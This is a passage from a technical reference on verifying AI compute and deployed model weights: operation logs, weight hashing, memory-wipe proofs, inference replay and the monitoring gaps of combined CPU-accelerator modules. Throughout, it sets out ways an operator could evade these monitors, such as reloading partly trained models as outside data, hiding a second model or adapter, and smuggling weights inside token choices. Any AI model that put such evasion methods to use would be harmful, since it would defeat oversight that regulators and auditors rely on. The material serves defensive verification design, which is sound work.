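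Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log with a million sources would be about 30 MB. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identity, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to show whether the source is an accelerator or outside data. They consider 30 MB insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. But a gigabyte exchange may consist of many small messages, and their method attaches the entire log to each one. In a single ring of 16,000 accelerators that train the 4-billion-parameter model, each chunk of gradients is 500 kB and the log is about 450 kB, so the log would nearly double the traffic. One remedy that Petrie and Aarne mention is to have intermediate points in the network combine the counts of whole groups.

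The log also requires an interlock on every link between accelerators that count as separate sources. If the interlocks are only in the network cards, messages over NVLink have no prefix. A verifier could then treat a rack of 72 accelerators as one source and add up their local counts, but this would attribute the whole rack's work to anything that leaves it.

The log records all work that could have contributed to a training run, so it may overcount the work that did. If an accelerator spent a month answering users' questions and then joined a training run, the log would count that month's operations toward the run unless the operator had restarted the accelerator first. Petrie and Aarne note that the log may also miss work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts to write examples of reasoning for training.

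### Data from outside the cluster

A developer could get around the log by saving a partly trained model, restarting the accelerators and loading the model again as if it were ordinary data. The new log would start at zero even though training had already used a lot of computation. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat outside data as a separate source, and the interlock records the data's size and a 32-byte hash.

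An auditor can later confirm that they inspected data with the same hash and found that people had produced it. The auditor would not have to read everything. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of records, however many records there are. That calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record, but model-written text may be hard to tell from human writing.

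Petrie and Aarne's alternative is to delay outside data. An auditor, or an entry in a public blockchain, could show that the hash existed some months earlier. They estimate that if the system stopped each run at 10^26 FLOPs and outside data had to be three months old, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from working on one model at the same time, and the interlock could impose that delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the data.

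They would let in small amounts of data without an explanation or a long delay, as long as the log recorded the running total. The size of this allowance is hard to choose, because the same number of bytes can take very different amounts of computation to produce. The 16-bit weights of the 4-billion-parameter model take up 8 GB whether its developer trained it on a billion tokens, with 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, or on a trillion, with 2.4 × 10^22.

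### When the local count is wrong

The interlocks can protect a logged count from later changes, but they cannot correct one that was wrong from the start. If an altered accelerator reports a tenth of its operations, every log downstream will contain that figure. O'Gara and colleagues similarly propose using meters on the chip to measure the amount of computation, for example by counting clock cycles, and separate checks of the cluster's configuration to establish which accelerators took part. They want both because a developer with accurate meters could still leave some of its accelerators out of the report.

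If the verifier has no reliable measurement from inside the package, the interlock could log the maximum possible number of operations, calculated as peak rate multiplied by running time. For accelerators running at 40% of their peak rate, the logged total would be two and a half times the actual number, and a developer with a limit of 10^26 FLOPs would have to stop after performing only 4 × 10^25.

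## Checking which model weights an accelerator runs

Some rules depend on which model an accelerator is running, which an operation count does not identify. For example, a regulator might let an operator serve only models that have passed safety tests. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that could check, among other rules, that only approved models are deployed.

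A verifier might want to establish any of three claims about an approved set of weights:

- **Loaded:** the weights entered the package at some point.
- **Resident:** the weights are in the package's memory now.
- **Used:** the accelerator computed a particular output with these weights.

An operator can load an approved model, overwrite it a minute later and answer questions with another one. It can also leave the approved model in memory while a second model beside it does the work. A hash of the traffic on the host link supports only the claim that the weights were loaded. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

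### Hashing the weights as they load

A hash, or short digital fingerprint, changes if even one bit of the file changes, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The monitor can therefore recognise a model without having a copy of it. The procedure could work like this:

1. Whoever tests the model fixes a reference file, with every weight in an agreed number format and the layers' arrays of weights in an agreed (canonical) order.
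2. They work out which part of the file each accelerator will receive. If eight accelerators share a 70 GB model, each typically gets about 8.75 GB, made up of a slice of every layer.
3. They cut each part into blocks, hash every block, and hash the list of block hashes to get a single approved value. With blocks of 1 MB and hashes of 32 bytes, the list for the whole model has 70,000 entries and takes up 2.2 MB.
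4. When the host loads the model, its software may send the arrays in any order and in pieces of any size. The monitor uses the destination addresses in the copy commands, and the operator's declaration of what belongs at each address, to put the data back into canonical order.
5. The monitor hashes the result in the same way and compares it with the approved value.

If a single H100 receives all 70 GB at the host link's one-way peak of 64 GB/s, the transfer takes about 1.1 seconds. The monitor has to hash 512 Gbit/s during that time, or store the data and hash it afterwards. nacicankaya estimates that reading the packet structure and hashing 400 Gbit/s would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) that costs about $4,000, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Hashing in blocks also lets several circuits share the work and shows where any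 values differ.

The same essay proposes hashing the traffic between the data centre's storage and its servers, at an estimated 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost. These links carry the model file before the host's software has converted it, so the bytes are more likely to match the reference file. However, the host could then send the accelerator different data already in its memory. A monitor on the host link would detect that substitution, but it would have to account for any changes the software made to the file.

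### Why a hash may not match, or may miss a change

A match with the approved weights is strong evidence that those bytes crossed the link, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of cheating because ordinary engineering also changes the bytes. The check also misses some changes, either because they leave the match intact or because they avoid the monitored link.

| What the operator does | Effect on the hash check | What the verifier would need |
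|---|---|---|
| Quantises the weights (rounds them to fewer bits) on the host | No match | An approved value for that number format |
| Quantises them on the accelerator | The original matches, but memory then holds the rounded version | The commands and the kernel that did the rounding |
| Rearranges the weights in memory | No match, although every value is the same | The declared layout |
| Encrypts the link | No match, because the encrypted bytes differ each time | The keys |
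| Copies the model from another accelerator | The host link carries no weights | A monitor on the accelerator links too |
| Adds an adapter later | The original model still matches | A check on every later transfer |

Operators routinely round and rearrange a model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights fits on one H100 only if each weight takes 8 bits or fewer, and kernels often run faster if the software first rearranges each matrix into the small tiles that the arithmetic units process. The operator could declare the conversion program, and the verifier could run it on the reference file and hash the result. This works as long as the program produces exactly the same bits every time.

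Honest operators also have reason to copy weights from one accelerator to another. An H100 can receive 70 GB over NVLink in about 0.16 seconds, so an operator starting many copies of a model might load the first from the host and then copy it to the other accelerators.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's output. One with 100 million weights takes up 200 MB at 16 bits, or 0.3% of the size of the 70 GB model. The operator can load it days later, or train it inside the package. More generally, Baker and colleagues warn that the model a cluster really uses could be encoded in inputs that look harmless. The monitor would therefore have to account for all incoming data, including data that doesn't look like weights.

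Hashes are better suited to a list of approved models than to a list of banned ones. If an operator changes the last bit of a single weight, the model behaves almost exactly as before but has a new hash. That change is enough to get a model past a list of banned hashes, whereas checking against a list of approved hashes would produce a mismatch that the operator has to explain.

### Checking that the weights are still in memory

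If the accelerator is trusted, the verifier can work out what is in its memory from a complete, readable record of the link traffic. If the accelerator is untrusted, the verifier has to test the memory directly.

The operation log that Petrie and Aarne propose begins with switching the power off. Whatever HBM holds afterwards must have arrived over the links since then, or the accelerator must have computed it from data that did. This rules out data left over from earlier work, but does not show that the approved weights arrived or stayed in HBM.

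An untrusted accelerator could falsely report that it had restarted, so the verifier would want to control the power directly. Data could still survive a power cut if someone had built non-volatile storage into the package. Cutting the power for longer would not clear that storage, so the verifier would have to inspect the hardware to find it.

**Reading back random blocks.** The verifier picks blocks of the reference file at random and asks the accelerator to return them. If 1% of the model is missing, 300 requests have a 95% chance of including a missing block. At 1 MB each, the 300 replies take about 5 milliseconds in total on the host link. The verifier could ask for hashes instead to save traffic, but it would have to send a fresh random number with each request to be hashed with the block. Otherwise the accelerator could discard the model and answer from a stored 2.2 MB list of block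 hashes.

An untrusted accelerator might not have the block at the address it claims, or might fetch it from the host or another accelerator when asked. Response times would be a weak test for fetching. An H100 reads 1 MB from HBM in 0.3 microseconds, and the reply then takes 16 microseconds to cross the host link. An accelerator fetching the block from elsewhere could start replying before the whole block arrived, so its reply might be only slightly late. Monitoring every link would give better evidence, because the monitor would record the block coming in. If nothing came in and the replies are correct, the package must have contained the data or a compressed form of it.

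Correct replies do not show what else is in the accelerator's memory. An H100 with 70 GB of approved weights has 10 GB left, enough for a second model with 20 billion 4-bit weights. An MI455X would have 362 GB left, enough for five more 70 GB models.

Petrie and Aarne also describe taking snapshots of the whole memory at random times and storing their hashes securely. An auditor later asks the developer for the full contents and for the code and inputs that explain how the memory changed from one snapshot to the next. This would reveal a second model, but only if the snapshots are genuine. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025) proposes taking them with a chiplet underneath the HBM, which would observe the memory traffic directly instead of relying on the accelerator's replies.

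Baker and colleagues suggest that network taps could upload enough data to fill most of a cluster's memory, then check that the cluster can return it. The data could be random numbers or the weights of a particular model. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, develops the version with random numbers, which is known as a proof of secure erasure. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so an accelerator that returns them all must have stored them all, overwriting whatever was there before. This works even if the hardware is untrusted.

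Filling an H100's 80 GB of memory takes 1.25 seconds at the host link's peak rate, and reading it back takes just as long. If the accelerator correctly returns 79 GB of random numbers without receiving help over its links, it had at most 1 GB left for anything else. To check a model in use, such as one with 70 GB of weights, the verifier could leave the weights in place, fill the other 10 GB with random numbers, and ask for blocks of both. At that moment, the package would have almost no room for a second model. Weights can usually be compressed a little, though, which could free some of the memory they occupy.

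The calculation depends on the accelerator's true capacity. If a package reports 80 GB but contains 96 GB, the operator keeps 16 GB that the test never reaches. samdorey also expects that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe. Even a small amount can matter, because the caches and local memory of an MI455X total 288 MB, more than the 200 MB adapter needs. The wipe also has to include the host and the rest of the cluster, or the operator could copy the old contents back afterwards. samdorey aims to do this in minutes rather than hours or days.

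An accelerator can't serve users while its memory is full of random numbers, because it needs free space for the results from earlier tokens. A verifier could therefore fill the memory only occasionally, and would have to rely on the link record between these checks. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) studies a related kind of test that also needs no trusted hardware. It examines whether the measurable effects of tasks that put a heavy load on HBM and the arithmetic units correspond to how busy the accelerator is. Such a test could help reveal unreported work, but would not by itself identify the weights.

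### Replaying inference on trusted hardware

A verifier can check whether an output came from the approved weights by running those weights on the same input and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues propose doing this for a random sample of prompts on a small cluster that the verifier provides and runs. The accelerator's operator controls what information leaves that cluster, so the verifier can use the weights and users' text there without taking them away. The link monitor supplies a record or hash of the inputs and outputs that actually crossed the link. The verifier doesn't need to trust the accelerator, because the check uses the accelerator's outputs rather than its reports about itself.

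Checking an answer can be much faster than writing it. The H100 in the earlier decoding example needs 23 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user, because it reads all 70 GB of weights for every token. A verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens together and read the weights once. The amount of arithmetic is the same, but it takes only about 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak rate.

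Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two honest runs can give different answers. Software makes these choices with a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the seed in the specification the operator has to follow, along with the weights, the number format and the sampling settings. With all of these fixed, the model should choose the same tokens again, apart from small numerical differences.

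These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back to 100, but if it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. An accelerator may add numbers in a different order when the batch size or the kernel changes. The effect rarely matters, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Every later token may then differ too, so comparing two separately generated answers would make an honest operator look dishonest.

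Karvonen and colleagues run the approved model over the operator's answer and calculate how far the answer departs from the verifier's predictions. They then test whether ordinary numerical noise could explain the difference. The other explanation is that the operator departed from the specification, for example by using other weights, a different number format or a different sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token). The test can therefore detect some changes that a hash of the loaded file would miss, such as rounding the weights after they arrive.

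In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how much freedom such a test leaves a dishonest operator. They considered an attacker who controls an inference server and smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. They developed two ways to estimate the legitimate numerical variation and tested their method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

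Cankaya and colleagues report that for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could send less than 0.5% of the information otherwise possible when the test is set to raise a false alarm in 1 case in 10,000. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so the test reduces the information each token could carry from about 17 bits to about 0.1 bits.

Even this small remaining leak adds up in a large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, where the attacker controls every answer, 200,000 accelerators each generating 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Without the test, it would take about 20 minutes.

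The figure of 0.1 bits is encouraging for identifying weights because it means the test rejects nearly all the token choices that the declared model and seed would not have produced. But a slightly altered model would choose the same token most of the time, so a verifier would have to combine small differences over many tokens. Anytime-valid tests, which the title of a follow-up on the smuggling problem mentions (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026), suit this situation. They let a verifier check the evidence after each new observation and stop at any time without raising the rate of false alarms.

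Operators could also remove the numerical variation by making runs replayable bit for bit. They would have to log what each batch contained, the kernel versions, how the work was divided among accelerators, and the seeds. Cankaya and colleagues also cite DeepSeek, which in 2026 released kernels for its V4 model that give the same result at any batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed.

The verifier would then need identical hardware for the replay, and might not trust the hardware's maker. Cankaya and colleagues suggest monitoring everything that enters and leaves this hardware, or imitating its arithmetic in software. Researchers have so far imitated individual arithmetic units in software, but not a whole inference system.

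Even an exact match may show only that the declared program produces the claimed result, which Baker and colleagues distinguish from showing that nothing else could feasibly have produced it. In one of their examples, the declared code switches to a safer model when a question concerns safety. The replay would reproduce the answers exactly, because the switch is part of the declared program, so the verifier also has to examine the code. An operator might also engineer a model whose answers a smaller model could predict. To counter this, they suggest requiring the operator to reproduce the model's internal activations as well as its final tokens.

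Replay also covers only the outputs the verifier knows about. An accelerator could produce every recorded answer with the approved weights and also run a second model, using spare compute time and memory. If the second model's results stay in the package, or leave through the remaining 0.1 bits per token, replay will not reveal that model. Filling the spare memory with random numbers would leave less room for a second model, at least while the test lasts.

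### How many answers to replay

Verifiers would replay only a random sample of the answers. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record in 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false. The chance that none of the 3,200 is false is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%. Raising the chance of detection to 99% would take about 4,600 checks. If 0.01% of the records were false, the verifier would need ten times as many checks for the same chance.

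The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so sampling takes little compute even for a very large operator. Replaying 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOPs. One H100 could do this in roughly nine minutes at 40% of its peak 8-bit throughput.

When the operator creates the records, it must not know which ones the verifier will pick. MIRI's design therefore samples from records the operator has already committed to, for example by handing over their hashes. The records must also include every output, and a monitor on the links can help check that they do.

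The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it checks. If the replay test catches only half of them, the chance of success with 3,200 checks falls from 96% to 80%. The test could miss many of them if the answers are short, or if the operator's model differs only slightly from the approved one.

Sampling is good at catching repeated violations but not rare ones. The 200,000 accelerators in the smuggling example could generate about 35 billion 1,000-token answers a day, so if 0.1% were false, that would be 35 million answers. If the operator used a banned model for only one answer that day, 3,200 checks would have about a 1 in 11 million chance of finding it. Enforcing a rule against even one dangerous answer would need some other safeguard.

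*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that random sampling is effective against an operator who wants to remain undetected, because one discovery is enough to expose them. The essay also points out that a failed check does not show whether the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the verifier's software misjudged an unusual case. If operators can explain away every failure as a malfunction, the checks lose much of their deterrent effect. In MIRI's design, the redundant replays on different trusted machines could help rule out errors on the verifier's side.

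If the operator says it lost some records, the verifier can compare the number lost with the normal hardware failure rate. Based on the Llama 3 training run, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If each failure destroyed 1,000 answers, about 3 in every million answers written that day would be lost, and a sample of 3,200 would have less than a 1% chance of including one. Hardware failure would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the operator couldn't produce several of the sampled records.

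## Processors that join a CPU and an accelerator in one module

The monitoring methods described so far assume that the CPU and the accelerator are separate parts, joined by a host link that a monitor can cover. Some newer systems put both in one module, where they exchange commands and data over a proprietary link. A monitor outside the module can still record what enters and leaves it, but it loses the command stream, which is its best evidence of what the accelerator was told to do. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

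### Cache coherence

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to a processor. When two processors share data, these copies can become outdated. For example, if the CPU caches the number 5 and the accelerator then changes the number to 6, the CPU may go on using 5. In a cache-coherent system, the hardware prevents this. Before one processor changes data, the hardware invalidates any copy in the other's cache, so the other processor has to fetch the new value the next time it needs it.

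A discrete accelerator on PCIe normally has no hardware that keeps its memory consistent with the CPU's, so software has to do this with explicit copy commands. *Hermes Attack* used such commands to reconstruct whole models.

With a coherent link, either processor can use the other's memory through ordinary read and write instructions, so a program can run without any copy commands. According to an Nvidia article on Grace Hopper, the advantage is that the link transfers only the data a program needs instead of whole pages.

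### Bandwidth, memory and layout

| System | Processors | CPU-to-accelerator bandwidth, both directions | CPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete H100 | Separate CPU and accelerator | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | Depends on the server |
| Grace Hopper (GH200) | One CPU, one accelerator | 900 GB/s | 480 GB |
| Grace Blackwell (GB200) | One CPU, two accelerators | 900 GB/s in total | 480 GB |
| Vera Rubin | One CPU, two accelerators | 1.8 TB/s in total | Up to 1.5 TB |
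| AMD MI300A | CPU and accelerator dies in one package | – | No separate memory; all dies share 128 GB of HBM |

Nvidia calls its CPU-to-accelerator link NVLink-C2C. The GH200 bandwidth, seven times that of PCIe, comes from Nvidia's datasheet, and the Vera Rubin figures come from Nvidia's rack specification. The 480 GB memory figure is half the 960 GB that Nvidia lists for a module with two Grace CPUs, although Nvidia's article on Grace Hopper gives a maximum of 512 GB. A GB200 has one Grace CPU and two accelerators, according to Red Hat's hardware catalogue. The table's bandwidth and memory figures for the GB200 assume that it uses the same Grace CPU as the other modules.

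The MI300A's CPU and accelerator dies are in the same sealed package, so a verifier would have to open the package to reach the connection between them. In Nvidia's modules, the CPU and the accelerators are separate packages on one circuit board. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), a study of Grace Hopper's memory system, cites a 2023 conference paper whose title describes NVLink-C2C as an "off package" link with 40 Gbit/s per pin. At that speed, carrying 450 GB/s in one direction takes at least 90 data wires. The wires run through the board, so someone with the right equipment might be able to reach them.

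Even if a tap could reach the wires, it would have to copy 90 or more fast signals in each direction without disturbing them, and then interpret a format that Nvidia controls. A relay that could also block traffic would delay every access by one processor to the other's memory.

The edge of the Vera Rubin board is a more convenient place to monitor traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* reports that the board no longer has standard slots for cables. HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip* lists five edge connectors and no other ports, and tentatively identifies two of the five as NVLink. If this description is right, all data entering or leaving the module passes through those five connectors.

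### Loading weights and starting a kernel

In all these systems, a model file arrives from storage or the network over the CPU's external connections, but the designs differ in what happens next.

| Event | Discrete accelerator | Nvidia's modules | MI300A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights reach the accelerator | Usually a bulk copy over PCIe | Bulk copy, individual reads or page migration over NVLink-C2C | No transfer, because both processors use the same memory |
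| The CPU starts a kernel | Message over PCIe | Message over NVLink-C2C | Message inside the package |
| The CPU reads the next token | Transfer over PCIe | Transfer over NVLink-C2C | Read from shared memory |
| Accelerators in different modules exchange data | Accelerator links or the network | Accelerator links or the network | Accelerator links or the network |

Nvidia's modules offer three ways to load the weights. In the first, software orders a bulk copy, as it would on a discrete accelerator. In the second, software leaves the weights in CPU memory and the kernels read them there. The second way works because both processors can use the same addresses. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which a page table translates into physical locations. Nvidia's Grace Hopper white paper (2023) shows that a discrete Hopper system has separate page tables for the CPU and the accelerator,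 while Grace Hopper has a service that lets the accelerator use the CPU's page table.

The third way is automatic page migration, which Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked out in detail. Hardware counters record how often the accelerator reads each region of CPU memory. After 256 reads, the counter alerts the driver (the software that manages the accelerator), and the driver moves a 64 KB page into HBM. The kernel does not have to wait for the move.

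If the program keeps reading in sequence, the driver predicts further reads and moves more pages at a time: 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. These six migrations bring in 32 pages, or 2 MB. Each read covers only 32 bytes, so in the simple case of one thread reading in order, the accelerator has read about 49 KB of those 2 MB from CPU memory by the last alert. The 16 GB model from the first example would arrive in about 46,000 migrations instead of one large copy. Anyone who could record the link would have to reassemble the model from small reads and scattered pages.

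A monitor outside the module cannot see the traffic between the CPU and the accelerator, including kernel launches, with their arguments and addresses, and every transfer between CPU memory and HBM. For a 16 GB model, it would see the model file arrive from storage, the question arrive as text and the answer leave as text. It would not see the token numbers, because the CPU converts the text into them inside the module. The kernels may arrive as compiled files, but the CPU can also compile them inside the module from source code.

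Traffic between modules still crosses the accelerator links or the network, so a monitor can still make the estimates based on gradients and activations. But some of that traffic may take a new form, because Nvidia's software lets an accelerator read memory in another Grace Hopper module directly over NVLink.

In principle, a verifier could still repeat the computation from a complete record of everything that entered the module, but would have to trust the CPU as well as the accelerator. Repeating it would also be harder, because a CPU runs many programs at once and small differences in timing can change which questions it groups into one batch. When the host link was visible, the record included the batches that the accelerator received, but with a module the operator would have to log them.

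### What PAGE404 found inside Grace Hopper

Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied page migration because it can leak information between customers. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature lets a data centre divide one accelerator into partitions and rent each to a different customer. The group ran a spy program in one partition of a GH200 and a victim program in another.

The spy repeatedly triggers migrations of its own pages and measures the delay before each page moves. All partitions share one driver, which handles migrations in stages, so the victim's kernel launches and memory requests can delay the spy's pages. The group recorded 100 traces of these delays for each of 20 language models. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 93.7%, while random guessing would be right 5% of the time. When they trained a classifier on one cloud provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, its accuracy was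 72%.

They also used the delays to estimate the total number of tokens in a prompt and its answer. For 20 prompts to Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the average error on the held-out tests was 4.6 tokens. The totals ranged from 23 to 146 tokens. The method estimates only this total, and it assumes that the model handles one request at a time.

A separate attack used the migration counters. The accelerator has only 256, which all partitions share, so a busy victim can take over counters that the spy was using. By checking which counters it had lost, the spy could tell ten standard computing kernels apart with an F1 score of 94.5%. The group had to modify the kernels to keep their data in CPU memory, because the counters ignore reads from HBM.

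Nvidia replied that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attacks do not need a shared NVLink connection.

The results show that signals inside the module can identify a workload that the external links do not reveal, but neither signal leaves the module. To measure the delays, a verifier would need to run its own program there, under a driver that the operator controls. The group modified Nvidia's open-source driver for its experiments, and an operator could do the same to change the delays. The language models were also small, with about 3 billion parameters or fewer.

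Direct access to the counters would help only a little. Each counter covers a 2 MB region, and together they cover 512 MB, about a thousandth of a GH200's CPU memory. They would show which of those regions the accelerator was reading heavily, but not what it computed from the data.

### More memory and a CPU inside the boundary

A self-contained workload has to fit within the monitored boundary. If that boundary is the module, the workload can use the CPU's memory as well as HBM. In a server with discrete accelerators, an accelerator can reach CPU memory only over the host link, where a monitor can record the traffic.

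At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 336 GB, which is too large for an H100's HBM but fits in the CPU memory of a GH200. The model uses 37 billion parameters, or 18.5 GB, for each token. If the accelerator fetches all of them from CPU memory for every token, a discrete H100 can generate at most 3.5 tokens a second for one user, and a monitor on its host link would record 18.5 GB per token. A GH200 has a faster link to CPU memory and could generate about 24 tokens a second, which makes it practical to run the model this way. That link is inside the module, so a monitor outside it would record only text.

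Experiments with discrete accelerators show how revealing such traffic can be. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one accelerator's reads from CPU memory while a language model on another accelerator kept part of its working data there. The reads slowed down while the model was generating an answer. The group used the length of these slowdowns to rank the model's answers by length, with a correlation of 0.99. Their method failed on a production system that wrote to CPU memory only in bursts. A monitor on PCIe would have measured the transfers directly in both cases.

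Training also benefits from the extra memory. With Adam, each parameter needs 16 bytes, but the accelerator constantly uses only 4 of them, for the 16-bit weight and its gradient. The CPU can store the other 12 and use them once per step. A 60-billion-parameter model would occupy 240 GB of one Rubin accelerator's HBM and 720 GB of Vera's memory. HBM alone could hold the training state for at most 18 billion parameters.

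Updating the weights on the CPU slows training only slightly. If each accelerator gets half of the link's bandwidth, it can send the gradients to the CPU and collect the new weights in about half a second. Nvidia's specifications give Vera a memory bandwidth of up to 1.2 TB/s, so reading and rewriting 720 GB takes another 1.2 seconds. By comparison, a step of a million tokens would take nearly four minutes at 40% utilisation. One pass over a billion tokens would take 2.6 days, and none of the intermediate results would have to leave the module. Peak rate and running time would still set the same limit on how much computation the module could do.

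Using both of a module's accelerators on one model exposes more to a monitor on the external links. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, the accelerators normally communicate through NVLink switches elsewhere in the rack, so data passing between them would leave the module unless the software sent it through the CPU.

Having the CPU inside the boundary also lets new kinds of work run without external traffic. When a model is being trained to write software, the CPU can run and test each attempt without sending anything out. The module can save the state of a training run in CPU memory, if losing it in a power failure is an acceptable risk. It can also store several models there, and Nvidia advertises running multiple models as a use for the shared memory in its Vera datasheet. A GH200 could move a 70 GB model from CPU memory to HBM in about 0.16 seconds. Even if an external monitor had hashed every model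 as it arrived, it would have no record of which one answered a given question.

Tests that fill the memory with random numbers must also cover the CPU's memory. A Vera Rubin module has about 2.1 TB of memory in total. Filling it over the module's network connections would take about 4.6 seconds at peak speed, and reading it back would take as long.

### Moving the monitor outside the module

The simplest response is to treat the module as the sealed unit and monitor its outer connections. This barely affects a monitor on the network card, the position Petrie and Aarne prefer, because that position never covered the host's command stream. But if the card connects to the CPU, its reads of HBM have to pass through the CPU, which gives an operator one more place to falsify them.

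A monitor on every external connection of a Vera Rubin module would need about seven times the bandwidth of one on an H100. The module has 6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and another 1.5 TB/s across 96 PCIe lanes, counting both directions. The verifier also has to decide whether local storage drives belong inside the boundary. If they do, the operator can load a model from them without the monitor recording it.

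Large training runs would still be visible from outside because they exchange data between modules, but the verifier needs evidence from inside the module to check which kernels ran or which model produced a response.

### Trusting the CPU's attestation

In attestation, a processor uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's other software. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme by the company EQTY Lab in which keys from the CPU and the accelerator sign a record of the initial software, and a session key then signs any code or data loaded later. Such a record could replace some of the information the monitor lost.

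Support for confidential computing currently varies by module. Petrie and Aarne found in April 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing did not support Grace. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Nvidia had fixed Grace's design before Arm finished its confidential computing standard, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). A software update therefore cannot add CCA to Grace.

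It is less clear whether Grace Blackwell supports confidential computing. A user who asked in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* whether all Grace Blackwell chips lacked support was told that only the small GB10 did. Nvidia also claims support across its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms in *Confidential AI Solutions*. However, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its reference design for confidential containers, lists only AMD and Intel CPUs. It includes the Blackwell B200 as a discrete accelerator, but no module with a Grace or Vera CPU.

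Vera has the hardware that Grace lacks. Tom's Hardware reports that it supports CCA and a feature called Coherent Device Assignment. This feature is meant to let a protected program share memory with a coherent accelerator. Earlier confidential systems gave up much of the benefit of shared memory. According to Nvidia's release notes for Hopper, accelerators could not access a protected program's memory directly, so the software had to pass data through a bounce buffer, a separate area that both sides could reach.

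Nvidia advertises confidential computing for single CPUs and whole racks in its Vera datasheet, but CCA support for Vera is not yet part of standard Linux. Nvidia's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists that support among the company's own changes to Linux.

Even full support would leave gaps, because an attestation shows which software started and the verifier still has to examine that software to decide what it could do. Petrie and Aarne add that these features do not stop an operator from running other software without attestation, and that Nvidia did not claim they protect against sophisticated physical tampering. They think attestation may be adequate for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, but less adequate between rival states.

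Confidential computing can also make other monitoring harder. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its CPUs, accelerators and NVLink connections. A tap on the wires between a CPU and an accelerator would therefore be of little use without the keys.

### Help from the maker

Nvidia could provide a record from inside the module without a physical tap. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia accelerator contains 10 to 40 small processors for internal management. One of them, the GPU System Processor, communicates with the CPU's driver and can access the whole accelerator, including the memory controllers. With new firmware, it might be able to log the kernel launches that no longer cross an external link.

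Only Nvidia could make that change, because the accelerator accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The change would avoid the long wait for new chips, but it would lose the main advantage of an external monitor, because the monitor would run on the same proprietary chip as the workload. Petrie and Aarne expect auditors to find the monitor harder to check there than on a dedicated guarantee processor. A state that does not trust Nvidia's accelerator would also have little reason to trust a log it produced.

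## What a link monitor can enforce without seeing the computation

A verifier that gets no trustworthy record from inside the module can still use a link monitor to block traffic. A rule may aim to prevent a computation, to limit its scale, or to contain its results, which means keeping them from leaving. Each aim needs a different condition on the links. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

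| Condition | Aim | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse inputs or commands | Prevent | New jobs, and running jobs that need something from outside | A job that already has its data and commands in the package |
| Restrict which accelerators communicate | Limit scale | One job spread over more accelerators than the rule allows | Separate jobs in each permitted group |
| Cap or delay traffic | Limit scale | Training that exchanges large updates often | Work within a group, and training with rare exchanges |
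| Withhold outputs | Contain | Use of the results elsewhere | The computation itself |
| Cut the power | Prevent | Everything, including work on data in memory | Nothing, until the power returns |

### Stopping a job that is already running

Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would halt an accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. The regulator could make each renewal depend on evidence that recent use had followed the rules. Unlike a link monitor that stops forwarding commands, this firmware could also halt a self-contained workload already in memory.

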